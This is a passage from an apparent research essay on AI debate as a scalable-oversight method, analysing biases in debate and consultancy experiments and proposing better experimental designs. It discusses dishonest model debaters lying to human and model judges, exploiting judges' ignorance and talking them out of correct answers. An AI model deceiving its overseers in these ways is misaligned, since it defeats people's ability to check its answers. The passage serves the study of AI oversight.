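Experimenters influence the mix when they select questions. Khan and colleagues dropped questions that careful readers had disagreed about, which probably removed many that depend on inference. But they also dropped questions that needed little context or that at least half of the hurried readers had answered correctly, which removed some of the easiest facts to find. The net effect on the mix is unclear unless someone classifies the remaining questions and reports accuracy for each class.

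Ordinary AI benchmarks have a similar problem. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) gives each question a difficulty between 0 and 1 and treats a benchmark as a distribution of difficulties. Across 25 benchmarks in seven fields, it found that mismatched distributions and large gaps in coverage were widespread. A mismatch is easier to correct, because an experimenter who knows a protocol's accuracy on each kind of question can recalculate its score for any future mix. But the 90/10/0 test contains no questions with missing concepts, so it gives no accuracy figure for them.

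The paper also defines the difference between two models separately at each level of difficulty, because a benchmark's average can hide where one model is ahead. An average can also hide where one protocol is better than another. Suppose a second protocol scores 74% on facts, 66% on inference and 50% on missing concepts. It scores lower than the first protocol on the 90/10/0 test (73% to 78%) but slightly higher on the future mix (61% to 60%).

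An experimenter also can't assume that upward and downward biases will cancel out. Suppose better debaters would overlook less evidence and so raise accuracy on factual questions from 80% to 90%. The test score would rise nine points to 87%, so the original test was biased downward by nine points. The same improvement would add only two points on the future mix, because only a fifth of those questions are factual.

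The calculation also assumes that judges do no worse than guessing on questions that require a concept they lack. If dishonest debaters could exploit the judge's ignorance and push accuracy on these questions down to 40%, the future score would fall from 60% to 56%.

### Distortions common to every gap

Some biases come from practices common to most debate experiments, regardless of what the judge lacks. These biases can affect the judge's accuracy after a debate and debate's lead over consultancy differently, so the direction of each bias depends on which result the reader cares about.

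**Debaters trained to be honest lie badly**, which biases the judge's accuracy upward. Small changes can make the dishonest side concede more often. After Khan and colleagues reworded part of their consultant's instructions, concessions affected another 3% of the questions. They point out that if the dishonest side always conceded, the judge would always be right, but the protocol would be useless on questions where the model did not know the answer either.

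Bad lying can also make debate's lead over consultancy look too small. A consultant has no opponent to expose its lies, so poor lies help judges more in consultancy than in debate. When Michael and colleagues used GPT-4, judges were right in 80% of consultancies and 78% of debates. With skilled people in its place, they were right in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. GPT-4 was also a poor debater, so it differed from the people in more than how well it lied. It quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repetition, compared with 3% for people.

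**Few experiments train debaters to win.** Most only instruct a model to debate, and some also select the most persuasive of several drafts. Kenton and colleagues note that the theory predicts accurate verdicts only once training has brought both debaters to their best strategies. It is uncertain whether skipping this training makes debate look better or worse than it is, because training could improve both honest and dishonest debaters.

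In error analyses, an honest debater's mistakes are easier to see than a dishonest one's. A researcher who reads a debate that the judge got wrong can find the quote that the honest debater should have used. Michael and colleagues explain that to spot a dishonest debater's missed opportunity, the researcher would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. A long list of honest debaters' mistakes therefore does not show that training would help honest debaters more than dishonest ones.

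The limited evidence from training suggests that tests with untrained debaters understate debate's lead over other protocols. Arnesen and colleagues found that the judge's accuracy rose as trained debaters became more skilled. They found no such rise when the judge read arguments from two independent consultants instead.

**Assigned consultancy is a weak comparison.** This inflates debate's lead but does not change its measured accuracy. Suppose a judge believes a consultant 80% of the time, whether or not the consultant is right. If the experimenter assigns the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right 50% of the time. If the consultant chooses its own answer and is right 84% of the time, the judge's accuracy is:

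(0.84 × 0.80) + (0.16 × 0.20) = 70%

A debate that gives 72% accuracy would lead by 22 points in the first comparison and by only two in the second.

Assigned consultancy contains too many wrong answers, but a typical one is easier for the judge to catch than a model's own mistake. Kenton and colleagues found that judges were worse at rejecting wrong answers when the consultant had chosen them than when the experimenter had assigned them. They suspect this is because a model chooses wrong answers on harder questions, while an experimenter assigns them to easy and hard questions alike.

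**Judges get little practice.** This usually makes accuracy look lower than it would be with experienced judges. In the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, judges improved by about four percentage points between their first ten questions and their last ten. They improved in every condition, so inexperience does not explain why the arguments failed to help. In the human debates over hidden stories, a third of the judges' mistakes came in debates they ended too soon, either after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Judges were wrong in 16% of all the human debates, so requiring another round could have raised accuracy by at most about five points.

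Practice may matter for model judges as well, but the evidence conflicts. Khan and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo up to four example debates with the correct verdicts, which raised its accuracy by about six points. Kenton and colleagues gave their judges up to six examples and found no significant improvement.

Some human judges were better prepared than real supervisors might be. Khan and colleagues chose 21 of 30 candidates, who then judged trial debates for five weeks before the main test. Michael and colleagues told judges the official answer after each debate. They also explained how the questions had been written, because judges had to pick the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. Part of what judges learned may have been how question writers think, which would bias the results upward.

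### Why shares of the gap closed cannot be ranked

Human debates over a hidden story closed about 80% of the gap, while snippets and arguments closed about 15% for judges with 90 seconds to read. The starting points and ceilings differed so much that these percentages do not measure the same thing, so they can't be used to rank protocols or gaps.

The judge's accuracy without debate can change the share of the gap that debate closes, even when the debates are equally good. Suppose two studies both have a ceiling of 100%. In each, debate leads the judge to the right verdict on 80% of the questions the judge cannot answer alone, but also leads the judge to abandon 5% of the answers the judge already knew. The judge knows 20% of the answers in the first study and 80% in the second, and without debate guesses between two options on the rest.

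| | Judge knows 20% | Judge knows 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Accuracy after debate | 83% | 92% |
| Share of the gap closed | 0.58 | 0.20 |

The debates have the same strengths and weaknesses in both studies, but the share is almost three times as large in the first. The five-percent loss causes the difference. When the judge knows more, the loss affects more questions and the gap left to close is smaller. Without that loss, both shares would be 0.60.

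Researchers in physics education have argued over a similar ratio called the normalized gain, which divides a class's improvement on a test by the largest improvement it could have made. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) describes one study in which classes with higher starting scores had higher normalized gains, and another that concluded the measure favors classes with lower starting scores. *Secondary Analysis of Teaching Methods in Introductory Physics* (2016), which covers about 50,000 students, found no correlation between a class's starting score and its normalized gain.

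That larger result is some reason to trust the ratio for comparing physics classes. The analysis behind it adjusted for the test and the teaching method, which was possible because many classes had used the same ones. Debate studies are too few and too varied for a similar adjustment. Unlike a physics teacher, a dishonest debater also tries to talk judges out of correct answers.

The share of the gap closed is also less reliable when the gap is small. If the judge's accuracy has a margin of error of 7.5 points, the share has a margin of 18 percentage points when the gap is 42.5 points wide and 75 when it is 10 points wide. These margins for the share ignore error in the starting point and the ceiling.

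*AgentHPOBench* (2026), which tests how well AI agents tune machine-learning systems, has the same difficulty with tasks whose baseline and reference scores are close. It limits each task's score to between −1 and 1 so that one task cannot dominate the average, but acknowledges that this does not make the scores less sensitive to noise. It therefore also reports several other measures and each task's result.

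Closing half the distance to a ceiling also means different things depending on how the ceiling is set. The score of a judge who reads the full story measures what the same judge could do without the handicap. The score of a panel of specialists measures what other people could do. A ceiling of 100% assumes that every official answer is correct and that someone could find it.

The share of the gap that a protocol closes also depends on the judge. When Khan and colleagues tried more capable model judges, consultancy closed a smaller share and debate's advantage grew. A single figure for either protocol would leave this out.

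Even ranking protocols by accuracy can mislead. In the study by Michael and colleagues, judges in human consultancies were usually right, which makes consultancy look useful. But under the study's scoring rule, which also counts confidence and effort, they averaged −1.24, worse than the −1 for guessing at once. Judges in human debates averaged −0.89.

Comparisons within a study are safer because the judges, questions and scoring are the same. They still do not show that a result would carry over to other protocols. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues raise this objection to earlier debate experiments, and they also object to using unaided accuracy as a baseline.

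### Experiments that would expose the bias

Experimenters could measure many of these biases by changing one part of the gap and keeping everything else the same.

#### With and without certified evidence

Khan and colleagues came closest to this when they compared debates containing only quotes, only arguments, or both. Removing the quotes took away the evidence as well as the guarantee that it was genuine. A more precise test would let debaters quote freely in both conditions but mark quotes as verified in only one. The difference in accuracy would estimate how much a result depends on verification, and so how much it might overstate success where nobody can verify the evidence.

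Such a test needs human judges. Khan and colleagues noticed that their model judges sometimes believed unverified quotes despite instructions not to, and a judge that ignores the labels would make certification seem less important than it is.

#### With time doubled

The pilot for the 90-second experiment came closest to this, but most judges in the main experiment stopped early. The five-minute limit in the follow-up was not very restrictive either, because Parrish and colleagues added the time by which three quarters of the better pilot judges had finished the first arguments to the time by which three quarters had finished the story. To learn how much extra time helps, an experimenter would have to set a limit that most judges reach and give them a reason to use the time.

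Some judges should get a debate and others only the source, with both groups tested at a given time limit and at twice that limit. If doubling the time helps unaided judges as much as the debate does, the debate may do little more than save time. If extra time barely helps them but a debate still helps, the judges probably lack something besides time.

#### With the gap widened in steps

Engels and colleagues did this most systematically, using many models as overseers and opponents. In their framework, a player's skill at a game is flat while its general ability is too low to play, then rises with ability, and flattens again when more ability no longer helps. An experiment that stayed within either flat range could suggest that the size of the gap does not matter.

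A study also needs at least three gap sizes to detect whether debate helps most at an intermediate one, and more to locate the peak. Carro and colleagues suggest there may be such a peak because, in their study and in Kenton and colleagues' work, debate sometimes made judges less accurate when the judges were either very weak or close to the debaters' level. They call this interpretation tentative, since they did not vary the gap directly. Debate also helped their human judges, even though those judges probably faced the largest gap.

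It also matters whether the judges or the debaters change. Kenton and colleagues widened the gap mainly by using weaker judges, but as AI improves, the gap will widen because the systems become stronger while human judges stay much the same. An experiment closer to that situation would keep the same judges and use successively stronger debaters.

Gaps in skill between debaters are hard to measure for human judges. Khan and colleagues rated three debaters at 141, 79 and −60 by how well they persuaded models. The lower two were further apart than the upper two, but people judged debates between copies of either of the lower two with similar accuracy. A gap that is large for a model judge may therefore make no difference to a person's accuracy.

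#### The same questions under two gaps

Kenton and colleagues' two versions of GPQA come closest to this design, but all their judges were models, and the two versions differed in more than the kind of gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* let the judge see everything and had no matching condition with hidden information. The hidden-story and timed-reading experiments drew on the same collection of questions but used different selections from it, as well as different judges and arguments.

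No published study appears to have put the same questions to human judges under two different kinds of gap. The simplest such study would use one set of recorded debates about stories. One group of judges would have no access to the story, and the other would have five minutes with it. Half of each group would see the debate, and no one would judge the same story twice. If debate added 25 points for the first group and five for the second, the different gaps would be the most likely reason, because the questions and debates would be identical.

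Existing research teams could run this experiment. If accuracy is around 75%, detecting a 15-point difference between the two benefits would take about 260 independent judgments in each of the four conditions, or just over 1,000 in all. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgments in their main test with people.

Researchers could use medical cases to compare three gaps. Doctors who could not see the patient's notes would have an information gap, and doctors with 90 seconds to read them would have a time gap. Lay people with the notes and plenty of time would have an expertise gap. All three groups could judge the same debates, and the performance of doctors with the notes and no time limit would be the ceiling for all of them.
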